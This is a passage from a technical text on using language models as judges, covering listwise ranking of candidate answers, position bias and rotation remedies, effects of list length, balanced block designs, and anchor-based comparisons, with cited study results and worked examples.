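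The wording of the instructions also adds noise. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judge models the same items under differently worded instructions, and subtracted the disagreement that appeared even when the wording stayed the same. Rewording had the largest effect when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, roughly three times the effect on the next most sensitive task. The other tasks were yes-or-no questions and choices between two texts, so the study doesn't show how stable longer rankings are.

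Orders are noisy too, so 4.6 bits is also an upper limit. The two totals measure partly different things, because grades include some information about the overall level, which an order can't express. Identifying the best of four answers takes only two bits, which either grades or an order can convey.

### Ranking eight rationales at a time

Ji and colleagues' August 2026 study is one of the largest applications of listwise ranking. It concerns multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model answer the same question and a rule, usually a majority vote, picks the final answer. A majority vote fails when most copies make the same mistake. Ji and colleagues tested whether a judge could identify the correct answers that had lost the vote.

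DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered each multiple-choice question at least 16 times, giving a rationale each time. Ji and colleagues then drew sets of eight candidates, and the same model ranked them in a separate call. The judge received the question, the answer options and eight anonymous rationales in shuffled order. It didn't receive the option each candidate had chosen, though a rationale often makes that obvious. A ranking counted only if it contained every candidate's label exactly once.

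The judge's score was its *rank AUC*, the probability that it places a randomly chosen correct candidate above a randomly chosen wrong one from the same set. Random ordering scores 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering scores 1. A set with two correct and six wrong candidates has 12 such pairs. If the correct candidates come first and fifth, the first is above all six wrong ones and the fifth is above three, so the rank AUC is 9/12, or 0.75. Unlike Kendall's tau, rank AUC ignores the order among the correct candidates and among the wrong ones.

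The judge's reliability varied a lot with the benchmark and the difficulty of the question. On sets with two correct and six wrong candidates, its rank AUC was 0.858 for MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, but only 0.557 for MuSR, a set of puzzles such as murder mysteries. It also did worse on questions that the model rarely answered correctly. Across four benchmarks and 15,336 questions, its rank AUC fell below 0.5 where correct answers were rarest. The same trend appeared when every set had two correct and six wrong candidates, so having fewer correct answers to rank doesn't fully explain it. On hard questions, the model's wrong rationales seem difficult to tell from right ones.

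Even so, the rankings improved the final answers. Ji and colleagues applied several rules to the same 81,390 sets, from 16,278 questions.

| Rule for choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 42.53% |
| Majority vote | 63.82% |
| Judge's first choice | 69.04% |
| Vote weighted by rank | 70.82–70.95% |

The weighted vote gives the candidate at rank *r* a weight of (9 − *r*)^*t*, then adds up the weights for each answer. With *t* = 0, every candidate counts equally and the rule is a majority vote. With *t* = 2, the weights are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. If the candidates at ranks 1, 2 and 4 give the correct answer and the other five share a wrong one, the correct answer wins by 138 to 66. Values of *t* between 2 and 4 gave the best results.

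The judge's first choice beat the majority vote by 6 to 8 points when at most 62.5% of all the candidates generated for a question were correct. When more than that, but not all, were correct, it did 3.2 points worse than the vote, because the vote was already reliable. Its advantage also shrank as the number of candidates grew, from 13.5 points with two candidates to none with 16.

These gains may partly reflect how Ji and colleagues generated the candidates. They prompted the model to consider a different answer option on each attempt, and made extra attempts when a question had too few correct or wrong candidates. Both steps probably affected how well a majority vote performed. The gain also depended on the model that wrote the answers. With 16 candidates from Mimo v2.5, the judge's first choice beat the vote by 37 points when Mimo's reasoning was off and by 3 points when it was on.

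Ji and colleagues also tested which information the judge used, on 713 sets in which incorrect candidates outnumbered correct ones. The rank AUC was 0.684 when the judge saw both answers and rationales, and about 0.65 when it saw only one of the two. When they moved the rationales to different candidates, the AUC fell to 0.482, about chance level. The judge was therefore relying on what each rationale argued, and a wrong answer with a persuasive rationale could still rank first.

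## The order in which candidates are shown

A judge that ranks four answers to a prompt has to read them in some order, and that order can bias its ranking. Pointwise scoring avoids this position bias, except for the sensitivity to rubric order that Xu and colleagues measured.

Judge models differ in which positions they favour. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o favoured answers nearer the top of the prompt, though only weakly. When it ranked answers directly, the correlation between two answers' relative positions and its preference was between 0.056 and 0.118 on three datasets, where 0 means no effect. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, found the opposite in a preliminary test, where their judge ranked five texts by qualities such as humour and put the first text last disproportionately often. They switched to comparing texts in pairs, with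 each pair shown in both orders. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models' choices shift towards the early options in long lists.

### One prompt in four orders

Suppose a judge scores each answer at its true quality, but adds 4 points to whichever answer it is shown first. On prompt 4 of the running example, the true qualities are 71 for A, 74 for B, 73 for C and 72 for D. If the evaluator lists the answers as A, B, C, D, A scores 75 and wins, although it is the worst of the four.

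The evaluator can *rotate* the list by repeatedly moving the first answer to the end until each answer has appeared in every position once. The right-hand columns show the Borda points from each ranking, from 3 for first place down to 0 for last.

| Order in the prompt | Judge's ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, D, A | B, C, D, A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
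| C, D, A, B | C, B, D, A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D, A, B, C | D, B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **3** | **9** | **7** | **5** |

Each answer wins once, when it comes first in the prompt, but the totals give the true order of B, C, D, A. Rotation works here because every answer gets the same bonus once, and the judge ranks the other three correctly each time. An unbiased judge would have produced totals of 12, 8, 4 and 0, so the bias halves the gaps between the totals.

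### Measuring the effect

An evaluator normally doesn't know the true order, but can still test for position bias by having the judge rank the same set under several shuffles. Three figures summarise how much the rankings differ:

- the average Kendall's tau between every two rankings
- the share of candidate pairs that change order at least once
- the share of first places that change from one shuffle to another

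For the four rankings above, the average tau is 0, all six pairs change order at least once, and no two rankings have the same winner. The same judge looks much better on prompt 1. When C is shown first, it overtakes B by 61 to 60, but the other five pairs never change order. The average tau is 0.83, and A always wins. The 4-point bonus is the same on both prompts, so these figures depend on how close the candidates are as well as on the judge.

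The share of pairs that flip at least once also tends to grow as the evaluator adds shuffles, because a pair has more chances to flip in 20 shuffles than in four. The average tau does not tend to grow with the number of shuffles.

A judge that samples its replies may change its ranking even when the order of the candidates stays the same. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) therefore repeats each judgment to separate random variation from the effect of order. It measures whether a judge repeats its verdict, whether the verdict stays the same when the candidates are reordered, and whether the judge favours particular positions.

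Slots also usually have labels, such as "A" or "Answer 1", and a model may favor a label regardless of the answer it marks. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) treats this as a separate bias from position bias. If the labels stay with their slots, shuffling the answers evens out both biases, so an evaluator needs to separate them only to find the cause.

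### Judges that favour no slot

Stronger judges often show little preference for either position in pairwise comparisons. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B.

A judge can choose the first and second answers equally often overall and still give verdicts that depend on their order, because a lean towards the first answer on one question cancels out a lean towards the second on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance. But when the study tested each question separately, position had a statistically significant effect on 24 of them.

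The same thing happens with lists of model answers. For *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), GPT-5.2 ranked five models' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, with the answers shuffled each time. If order had no effect, each slot would win about 20% of the time, but the actual shares ran from 17.9% to 22.4%. The average tau between rankings of the same answers was 0.776, which means two rankings differed on about 11% of pairs on average. Agreement on the first choice was 0.710, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge ran at its least random setting, so order probably caused most of the disagreement. The five models were versions of one Llama model, and some of their answers may have been nearly equal in quality.

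*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) found a larger gap between the two measures when judges chose the best of three or four generated images. Each judge saw 300 sets in three rotated orders. A judge with 4 billion parameters picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% for an even spread, and changed its choice on 59.7% of sets. An 8-billion-parameter version picked the first image 27.3% of the time, almost exactly the even share, but still changed its choice on 43.0% of sets.

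Similar quality among the candidates explains only part of this. The smaller judge changed its choice on 62.8% of the sets with the narrowest range of human ratings and on 53.6% of those with the widest.

### Even exposure, inconsistent preferences

In the most detailed study of this difference, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) recommend movies or books by ranking them for users with known tastes. Each model ranked lists of 15, 25 or 50 items, with every list shuffled into 20 different orders. They took the rankings from label probabilities, with no random sampling, so differences between a model's rankings of the same list came only from the input order.

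They measured consistency at three levels:

- *Pairwise instability* groups the shuffles by where two items stood in the input, for example one near the start and one near the end. It then takes the highest rate at which one item beat the other in any group, minus the lowest.
- *Global inconsistency* finds the single ranking that best fits all 20 results, and gives the share of pairwise preferences that contradict it.
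- *Output consistency* is the average Kendall's tau between the rankings.

The level of pairwise instability is hard to interpret on its own, so the measure is more useful for comparing methods. With three regions in the list, there are nine groups, so 20 shuffles leave only about two rankings per group. Even a moderate effect of order can then produce a large difference between groups.

Bito and colleagues also measured *exposure*, the chance that an item in a given input slot ends up in the top five. In a list of 25, every slot should have an exposure of 20%. They compared ordinary ranking with three remedies. One ranks the list in three shuffled orders and merges the results using Borda points. Another, repeated selection, has the model pick the best item, removes it, reshuffles the rest and repeats. The last, STELLA, first measures how the model treats each slot, then uses this to correct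 its estimate of which item is best.

These are the results for Llama with 25 movies. The hit rate is the share of lists with a relevant movie in the top five, and a pass is one run of the model over the list.

| Method | Passes | Hit rate | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 1 | 0.556 | 0.478 | 0.115 | 0.636 |
| Three shuffles merged | 3 | 0.548 | 0.299 | 0.083 | 0.748 |
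| Repeated selection | 25 | 0.563 | 0.197 | 0.059 | 0.827 |
| STELLA | up to 10, plus calibration | 0.592 | 0.833 | 0.365 | 0.118 |

Ordinary ranking gave items in early slots less exposure than those in later slots. STELLA made exposure much more even, but its rankings were the least consistent by all three measures. Its tau stayed below 0.13 for every combination of model and dataset. At a tau of 0.118, two rankings disagree on 44% of pairs, while random orders would disagree on 50%. Evenly distributed exposure doesn't show that preferences are consistent, because a program that ignored the movies and returned a random order would have perfectly even exposure.

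STELLA's rankings weren't random, though, since it had the highest hit rate in all six combinations. It updates its estimates using only the model's first choice, so it probably learns more about the top of the list than about the rest. Kendall's tau, which covers the whole list, penalises this heavily. Errors lower in the list may not matter to someone who wants one good recommendation, but they do affect Borda points, which depend on every place.

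Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, found that a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was also inconsistent on similar tasks. The average tau between rankings from different shuffles was 0.71 for ten movies, 0.63 for ten books and about 0.5 for lists of thirty. The rankings involved random sampling, so order explains only part of the disagreement.

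These values may not apply to judge models, because ranking products for a user's taste is quite different from judging four long answers against written criteria. But GPT-5.2's rankings of model answers show a milder form of the same problem. The results are fairly even across slots, though the rankings are not fully consistent.

### Remedies and their cost

Randomly shuffling the candidates once per prompt is the remedy that takes the least compute, because it needs no extra calls. Over hundreds of prompts, each system gets the favoured slots about equally often, so position bias becomes noise that mostly averages out. With only five prompts, one system could easily come first three times. A single shuffle also helps little when choosing the best answer to one prompt. On prompt 4, the biased judge picks whichever answer comes first, so it picks B only one time in four.

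Averaging several shuffles makes each result more stable but requires one call per shuffle. In the 2025 recommendation study, merging three shuffles with Borda points raised the tau from 0.71 to 0.79 for ten movies and from 0.63 to 0.72 for ten books. The share of relevant items in the top five didn't change in either case.

Averaging helped more in Seo's test, where position had a larger effect on the judge. Showing the smaller judge the images in three orders and taking a vote raised its advantage over random choice from 0.039 to 0.065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always choosing the best image would have given 0.199. The median time per decision rose from 3.5 to 10.6 seconds.

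Rotation puts every candidate in each slot exactly once, while independent shuffles do so only on average. Four random shuffles of four answers put each answer first exactly once only 9% of the time. Rotation needs one call per candidate, and every call includes the whole list. For prompt 4, the judge reads 16 answers, compared with 4 for pointwise scoring and 24 for pairwise comparison in both orders.

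There is some reason for caution about saving money by using two orders and adding more only when the results differ. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on recommendation lists of 20 items and compared the instability between two orders with the instability across four new ones. The correlation was between −0.06 and 0.28, so agreement between two orders was a weak predictor of what other orders would produce.

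Another option is to accept a choice only if the judge makes it in every rotation. Seo's smaller judge made the same choice in all three orders on 40% of sets. It did much better than random on those sets and slightly worse than random on the rest. The larger judge still beat random choice on the sets this rule rejected, so applying the rule to it mostly discarded good decisions. Agreement with a second judge isn't a safe substitute either, since two judges may agree simply because they favour the same slots. When the smaller judge agreed with a weaker one that also favoured early slots, its choices were worse than random.

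If the judge's label probabilities are available, an evaluator can measure its slot preference and subtract it. Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Emptiness*, do this for search by running the model again with the documents left blank. For a list of *n* candidates, the corrected score is:

corrected score = p − α(p_blank − 1/n)

Here *p* is the probability of a candidate's label and *p_blank* is the probability of that label when all the documents are blank. The factor α is larger when the model is less certain. If a judge puts 40% of its probability on the first of four blank answers, that is 15 percentage points more than an even share of 25%, and the formula subtracts α times those 15 points.

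This needs one extra pass. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it matched or beat averaging ten shuffles and raised average search quality on five web-search datasets from 49.9 to 54.9 out of 100. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose only from 66.0 to 66.2.

Developers can also train a model to resist position bias. Lv and colleagues shuffled the training lists, but severe bias remained in their smallest model. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) added rotated copies of the training lists for a 7-billion-parameter search model. They also gave more weight to changes in position that were rare in the model's output, such as from the last input slot to first place. Training took about seven hours on four A100 GPUs.

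With these changes, shuffling the input lowered the model's average search quality only from 52.4 to 52.0, compared with a drop from 51.6 to 49.8 for a similar model without them. But the new model did worse than RankZephyr when the relevant document was already in one of the first three slots. Some of RankZephyr's apparent skill may have been a tendency to keep the original order, which helps when that order is good.

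Some developers try to reduce the effect of order by changing the model's reward or design. *R³-SQL* (2026) trains a model to rank database queries. The model receives a reward of 1 for preferring the correct query in a pair and another 0.5 if it still prefers that query after the two are swapped. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes a recommendation model that, in a single pass, gives each item the same score regardless of input order. These methods require access to the model itself, so an evaluator using a commercial provider's judge is usually limited to reordering the candidates in the prompt.

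### What rotation can't repair

Rotation puts every answer in each slot once, but it mostly keeps the same neighbours together. Suppose the judge has no preference for any slot, but adds 4 points to whichever answer comes directly after A, because A is the weakest answer and makes the next one look better. The evaluator rotates the order A, D, C, B on prompt 4. D follows A in three of the four orders, and each time D rises to 76 and wins. In the fourth, A comes last and B wins. The Borda totals are D 10, B 9, C 5 and A 0, so the third-best answer, D, ranks first.

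Four different orders correct this particular bias:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Each answer appears once in every slot and once directly after every other answer. B, C and D each get the bonus once, and the totals of B 10, C 8, D 6 and A 0 match the true order. This takes no more calls than rotation.

Position bias can also depend on the positions of both items in a pair, according to earlier work by Tang and colleagues that Qiao and colleagues cite. Rotating A, B, C, D doesn't fully balance these relationships, because A comes before B in three of the four orders. Adding the reverse of each order puts A before B half the time, but doubles the number of calls. Using all 24 orders covers every arrangement of four answers, but this approach quickly becomes impractical for longer lists.

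Even showing the candidates in every possible order can leave one at a disadvantage. If the judge favours whatever follows A, A never benefits, because it can't follow itself. Reordering also has no effect on a judge's preference for long answers or for its own style.

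## How many candidates to show, and how to link separate lists

An evaluator with 20 or 100 answers to rank has to choose between one long list and several short ones. Judges tend to make more mistakes on long lists, but results from separate short lists are hard to combine.

### What happens as the list grows

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues measured how often language models picked the one right option from sets of 5 to 160. The tasks included finding the passage that answers a question, diagnosing hospital patients and classifying scientific papers. Accuracy fell on every task as the sets grew. These are the results on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset.

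| Model | 5 options | 160 options |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 88.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.3% | 91.2% |

GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, made the right diagnosis 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Asking smaller models to reason step by step or to criticise their first choice sometimes raised their accuracy, but it still fell as the number of options grew.

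Some of this fall is unavoidable, because every extra wrong option is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model has an independent 99.6% chance of preferring the right option to each wrong one. It would be right about 98% of the time with 5 options, but only 53% of the time with 160. GPT-5.4 did better than that, so the fall alone doesn't show that long lists make its judgments less reliable.

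Lin and colleagues also tested whether prompt length caused the drop in accuracy by adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without changing the options. Accuracy fell by at most half a point on HotpotQA and 8.5 points on the diagnoses. This test is limited because a model can ignore irrelevant text but has to read the options. The paper-classification task is better evidence against length as the cause, because accuracy still fell even though the prompts with 160 options had only about 1,400 tokens.

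The right option's lead over the strongest wrong one, measured by the model's probabilities, also shrank as the sets grew, and was negative at 160 options for Llama and Phi on HotpotQA. Lin and colleagues attribute this mainly to falling confidence in the right option, because the strongest wrong option's score stayed fairly stable. However, adding options to a list normally lowers the probability of each existing one, and the best of 159 wrong options is usually stronger than the best of four. These two effects could produce the same pattern even in a model that handles long lists well.

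Position bias is a clearer sign of a problem. The right option was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, but with 160 possible diagnoses, Llama chose one from the first fifth 81% of the time, Phi 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. Numbering the options backwards didn't remove the effect, so the models weren't just choosing low numbers. In another test, Lin and colleagues inserted the right answer at different points in the list. The later it came, the more often the model kept the wrong option it had preferred before.

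With 160 options, two remedies each raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points on HotpotQA and on the diagnoses. The first splits the options into small groups, has the model pick a winner from each, and repeats this with the winners until one is left. The second shows the model the full list in several shuffled orders, then has it choose among the options it picked in those rounds. The detailed figures for Llama on HotpotQA follow.

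| Method | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 1 | 57.5% |
| Splitting into groups | 42 | 71.0% |
| Shuffling | 5.8 | 76.5% |

The figure for shuffling is doubtful. When Lin and colleagues repeated that method with five random seeds on the same task and model, its average accuracy was 54.4%, lower than with one list. They don't explain the discrepancy. Splitting can lose the right option, because an option that loses in its group isn't considered again. Groups of 10 or 20 generally worked better than smaller ones.

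### Stronger judges and harder tasks

In these experiments, the model had to pick one right option, and most of the models were small. A judge ranking answers usually has no single right option to find and may have to get the whole order right.

The evidence on stronger judges is patchier. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges of research agents, which are systems that search for evidence and write up what they find. The judges were less accurate when they had to pick a verified answer from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when there was only one. Again, some drop is unavoidable with more alternatives, but the drop was largest when the judges had to assess the agents' long records of searching and reasoning.

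*ECHO* (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro identify the paper that an anonymous peer review was about by ranking 20 candidates in one prompt. Its ranking scored 0.370, barely above the 0.364 of a simpler system, on a scale where 1 means the right paper always comes first. But without extended reasoning, the same model also failed to improve on the simpler system when it scored the papers one at a time, so the length of the list may not have been the problem.

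In a more direct comparison from search research, Dedov (2025, *JointRank*) had GPT-4.1-mini rank 1,000 shuffled passages by relevance. Ranking them all in one call scored 57.7 on a scale where 100 means the best possible top ten. Splitting the passages into overlapping lists of 100 and combining the results raised the score to 70.9. It also cut the time from 21 seconds to 8, because the calls ran in parallel.

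Training can help a model rank more candidates at once. *ResRank* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that untrained models ranked a whole pool worse in one call than in a series of overlapping lists, but that models trained to rank whole pools could do better in a single call. *GroupRank* (2025) reports that a model trained to judge passages in groups improved as the groups grew.

No list length is clearly best for untrained models. In Dedov's tests on eight search datasets, lists of 10 scored 51.4 on average and lists of 20 scored 49.9, even though each passage appeared in twice as many lists when the lists were longer. Two of the datasets account for the whole difference. Search passages are much shorter than most chatbot answers, so a judge that ranks 20 passages well may rank 20 answers poorly.

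An evaluator can show the model all the remaining candidates in each call but ask for only part of the ranking. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) has the model pick the best and worst of 100 passages, removes both, and repeats. This takes 50 calls instead of 99 and produces a complete ranking almost as good as the one from picking only the best each time. The model still reads 100 passages, then 98, then 96, and so on, for a total of 2,550.

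### Why points from separate lists don't add up

Suppose four more systems, E to H, join the running example. Their answers to prompt 1 have true qualities of 48, 45, 40 and 35. The evaluator shows the judge A to D in one list and E to H in another, and the judge ranks both lists correctly.

| List 1 | Quality | Points | List 2 | Quality | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 3 | E | 48 | 3 |
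| B | 60 | 2 | F | 45 | 2 |
| C | 57 | 1 | G | 40 | 1 |
| D | 51 | 0 | H | 35 | 0 |

E gets as many points as A and more than B, although B's answer is better. D gets no points, although its answer is better than every answer in the second list. If each prompt used new random groups, this luck would mostly average out over hundreds of prompts, but the averaging wouldn't help someone who needs the best answer to prompt 1.

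Having the judge also score the answers in each list, then merging the lists by score, can give misleading results because judges can be stricter in one call than in another. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) gave three commercial models the same 30 research proposals 200 times, in a different order each time, and had them accept or reject each one. All three models were noticeably stricter in some calls than in others, and GPT-5.4-mini varied most. According to the statistical model that Li and Ding fitted, a proposal with an even chance of being accepted by GPT-5.4-mini in a typical call would have about a 75% chance in a call one standard deviation more lenient, and about 25% in a call one standard deviation stricter.

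Verdicts within a call also affected each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance.

### Finding only the best

Someone who only needs the best answer can run a knockout. With 16 answers, the judge ranks four lists of four, then ranks the four winners in a fifth list, which takes five calls in total. If the judge is consistent, the best answer wins both its first list and the final. The second-best answer may be eliminated in the first round if it shares a list with the best.

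An evaluator looking for the best few answers can promote several from each list, but a strong list may contain more good answers than the evaluator can promote from it. Clavié, Shandilya and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Deal With It* for search, where a quick first search already gives a rough order. They split 100 passages into five lists of 20 and promoted the top four from each to a final list.

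Suppose the ten best passages are all among the first 20 in the rough order. If the evaluator puts passages 1 to 20 in the first list, 21 to 40 in the second, and so on, all ten end up in the same list and six of them are eliminated. Assigning passages to the lists in rotation avoids this. Passage 1 goes to the first list, passage 2 to the second, and passage 6 back to the first, so each list gets four of the first 20.

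With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, dealing gave an average search quality of 57.6 out of 100, compared with 54.9 for consecutive blocks. Random lists scored 57.4, so shuffling is nearly as good as dealing when four passages advance from each list. With a different first search and only one passage advancing from each list, random lists scored 1.3 points lower than dealt ones. Someone judging chatbot answers could get a similar rough order by first scoring each answer on its own.

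### Lists in which everyone meets

A knockout gives little information about the answers that lose early. For a fair ranking of the whole pool, each candidate should face the same rivals. A *balanced incomplete block design*, which statisticians first developed for planning experiments, does this with short lists by putting every candidate in the same number of lists and every pair of candidates together equally often.

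Thirteen candidates fit into 13 lists of four:

| List | Candidates | List | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 10 | 8 | 8, 9, 11, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5, 11 | 9 | 9, 10, 12, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 6, 12 | 10 | 10, 11, 13, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 7, 13 | 11 | 11, 12, 1, 7 |
| 5 | 5, 6, 8, 1 | 12 | 12, 13, 2, 8 |
| 6 | 6, 7, 9, 2 | 13 | 13, 1, 3, 9 |
| 7 | 7, 8, 10, 3 | | |

Each new list is made by adding 1 to every number in the previous list, going back to 1 after 13. Each candidate appears in four lists, with three rivals in each, and meets all 12 rivals exactly once, so its total Borda points equal the number of rivals it beat. A perfectly consistent judge would give the best candidate 12 points, the next 11, and so on down to 0. In the order shown, each candidate also appears once in every slot, which evens out simple position bias.

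The table below compares the cost for one prompt.

| Method | Calls | Answers read |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 13 | 13 |
| 13 balanced lists of four | 13 | 52 |
| All pairs, in both orders | 156 | 312 |

The balanced lists take as many calls as pointwise scoring, but the judge reads four times as many answers. Comparing all pairs in both orders takes 12 times as many calls as the lists, and the judge reads six times as many answers, but each pair gets two verdicts instead of one. With the lists, no second verdict can offset a mistake between two candidates before it affects the totals.

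Balanced designs exist only for certain numbers of candidates. If each pair meets once in lists of four, each candidate's number of rivals must be divisible by three. This works for 13 candidates, which have 12 rivals each, but not for 20, which have 19. Large pools also need many lists. Clavié and colleagues note that 100 candidates in lists of 20 need at least 30 calls for every pair to meet, while their knockout needs six.

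Dedov therefore recommends designs that don't compare every pair directly. One of them puts 100 candidates in a 10-by-10 grid and uses each row and each column as a list, which makes 20 lists. Each candidate appears in two lists, with only 18 of the other 99 candidates, but chains of shared candidates link all the lists. A simpler option is to shuffle the pool, cut it into lists, and repeat this a few times.

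Incomplete lists lose some of the order even when the judge never makes a mistake. In simulations with such a judge, the grid scored 0.76 out of 1 for recovering the top ten, while lists drawn at random scored 0.62. The grid's score was 0.68 when Dedov averaged how often each candidate won, which makes no allowance for weak opponents.

### Anchors

Another way to link separate lists is to include the same reference answer, called an anchor, in every list. If an anchor with a true quality of 55 is added to both of the earlier lists for prompt 1, A, B and C rank above it, and D, E, F, G and H rank below it. This shows that C is better than E, although they were never in the same list. It doesn't show whether D is better than E, because both rank below the anchor.

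An anchor also restores some of the absolute meaning that a ranking loses. Suppose the evaluator adds an answer of quality 70, just good enough to publish, to each list in the running example. The order becomes A, anchor, B, C, D on prompt 1 and B, C, D, A, anchor on prompt 4. The reader can now see that all four answers to prompt 4 are good enough to publish, but only A's answer to prompt 1 is.

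Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval avoid comparing every pair of models by comparing each model's answers only with those of one anchor model. Their results therefore depend heavily on which anchor they use. This table shows how many of the five prompts each system in the running example would win against anchors of different quality.

| Anchor's quality | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
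| 58 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 70 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An anchor that always wins or always loses doesn't distinguish the systems at all. Those in between separate some of them but not others.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found the same pattern in real comparisons. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard, then checked what ranking each model would have produced as the only anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model. The ranking it produced had a Kendall's tau of 0.957 with the ranking from all pairs. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model, at 0.818. With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, o3's tau was only 0.662. The weakest models also made poor anchors.

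o3 was a bad anchor because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison *informative* if two models get different verdicts against the anchor. This happened 45% of the time with o3 and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure. Detecting that one model beats another 55% of the time takes about 617 informative prompts. With o3 as the anchor, that means 1,372 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as Arena-Hard has.

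The choice of anchor affected agreement with human rankings about as much as the choice of judge. The difference in tau between the best and worst anchors was 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The difference between the best and worst judges, using all pairs, was 0.18.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding anchors when there are only three models, since testing all three pairs takes no more comparisons than testing each model against an outside anchor. For larger pools, they suggest using a mid-ranking model as the anchor and running a small trial first. Ten prompts and eight models were enough to predict quite accurately which anchors would be informative.

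They tested only pairwise comparisons. A badly chosen anchor should do less harm in a list, because the judge still compares the candidates with each other, but it would do little to link one list to the next. Their advice also makes it harder to track progress over time, because a middling anchor becomes a weak one as models improve. Replacing it breaks the link with older results unless the evaluator uses both anchors for a while.

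### Placing one answer among graded references

The judge can assess each candidate by placing it among several anchors of known quality. *LINKAGE* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for open-ended questions. The judge sees four or eight reference answers, sorted from best to worst, and decides where the new answer belongs. Each candidate has its own call, so candidates can't affect each other's results. With four references, assessing 13 candidates takes 13 calls, and the judge reads 65 answers in total.

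One example in the LINKAGE paper is the question "What is wifi vs bluetooth?" One candidate gives advice on setting up an Apple Watch, and human raters gave it 0 out of 3. Another explains how to share a phone's internet connection over Bluetooth, and they gave it 2. Pointwise scoring gave the two candidates 5 and 6 out of 10. In pairwise comparisons with the references, each beat only the worst one, so they tied. With LINKAGE, the judge ranked the first candidate below all four references and the second above all of them. That is the right order, although first place is generous for an answer that humans rated 2.

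The overall gains were less clear. The judges were Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, which are now very old. These were the correlations with human ratings on 55 search questions.

| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Score, with references shown | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Pairwise against references | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Place among references | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Place among references, with worked examples | 0.47 | 0.43 |

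Without worked examples, most of the benefit on these questions came from showing the judge the references, whether it then scored or ranked. Adding worked examples helped Mistral even more but made almost no difference to GPT-3.5. On a larger set of 500 questions, Mistral did much better when ranking than when scoring (0.38 against 0.25), even without worked examples, but GPT-3.5 gained little from ranking.

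The method needs graded references for every question. Where no human-written ones existed, Yang, Bi and colleagues had GPT-4 write a good answer and other models write worse ones. Candidates' places among these references still matched human ratings better than plain scores did. Four references leave only five possible places, so many of 13 candidates will tie, as they would on a five-point scale.

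### Linking prompts through shared criteria

Balanced lists rank all the answers to one prompt, but they don't show whether the best answer to prompt 1 is better than the best answer to prompt 4. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, link prompts by asking the same yes-or-no questions about every candidate. Their candidates are documents that a search engine found for a query.

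The judge first compares the documents for each query in lists of ten. A statistical model then uses these comparisons to give each document a score *s*. The difference between two documents' scores determines how likely one is to beat the other. Adding 5 to every score for a query would leave these differences unchanged, so the scores have no fixed zero and can't be compared across queries. The schedule for assigning documents to lists mostly keeps middling documents apart from outstanding ones, because listing them together would lower the middling documents' scores.

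The judge then answers five questions about each document, from easy ones, such as whether it is on the right topic, to hard ones, such as whether it covers the topic in depth. For each query, Schmidt and colleagues convert the scores as follows:

calibrated score = τ·s + α

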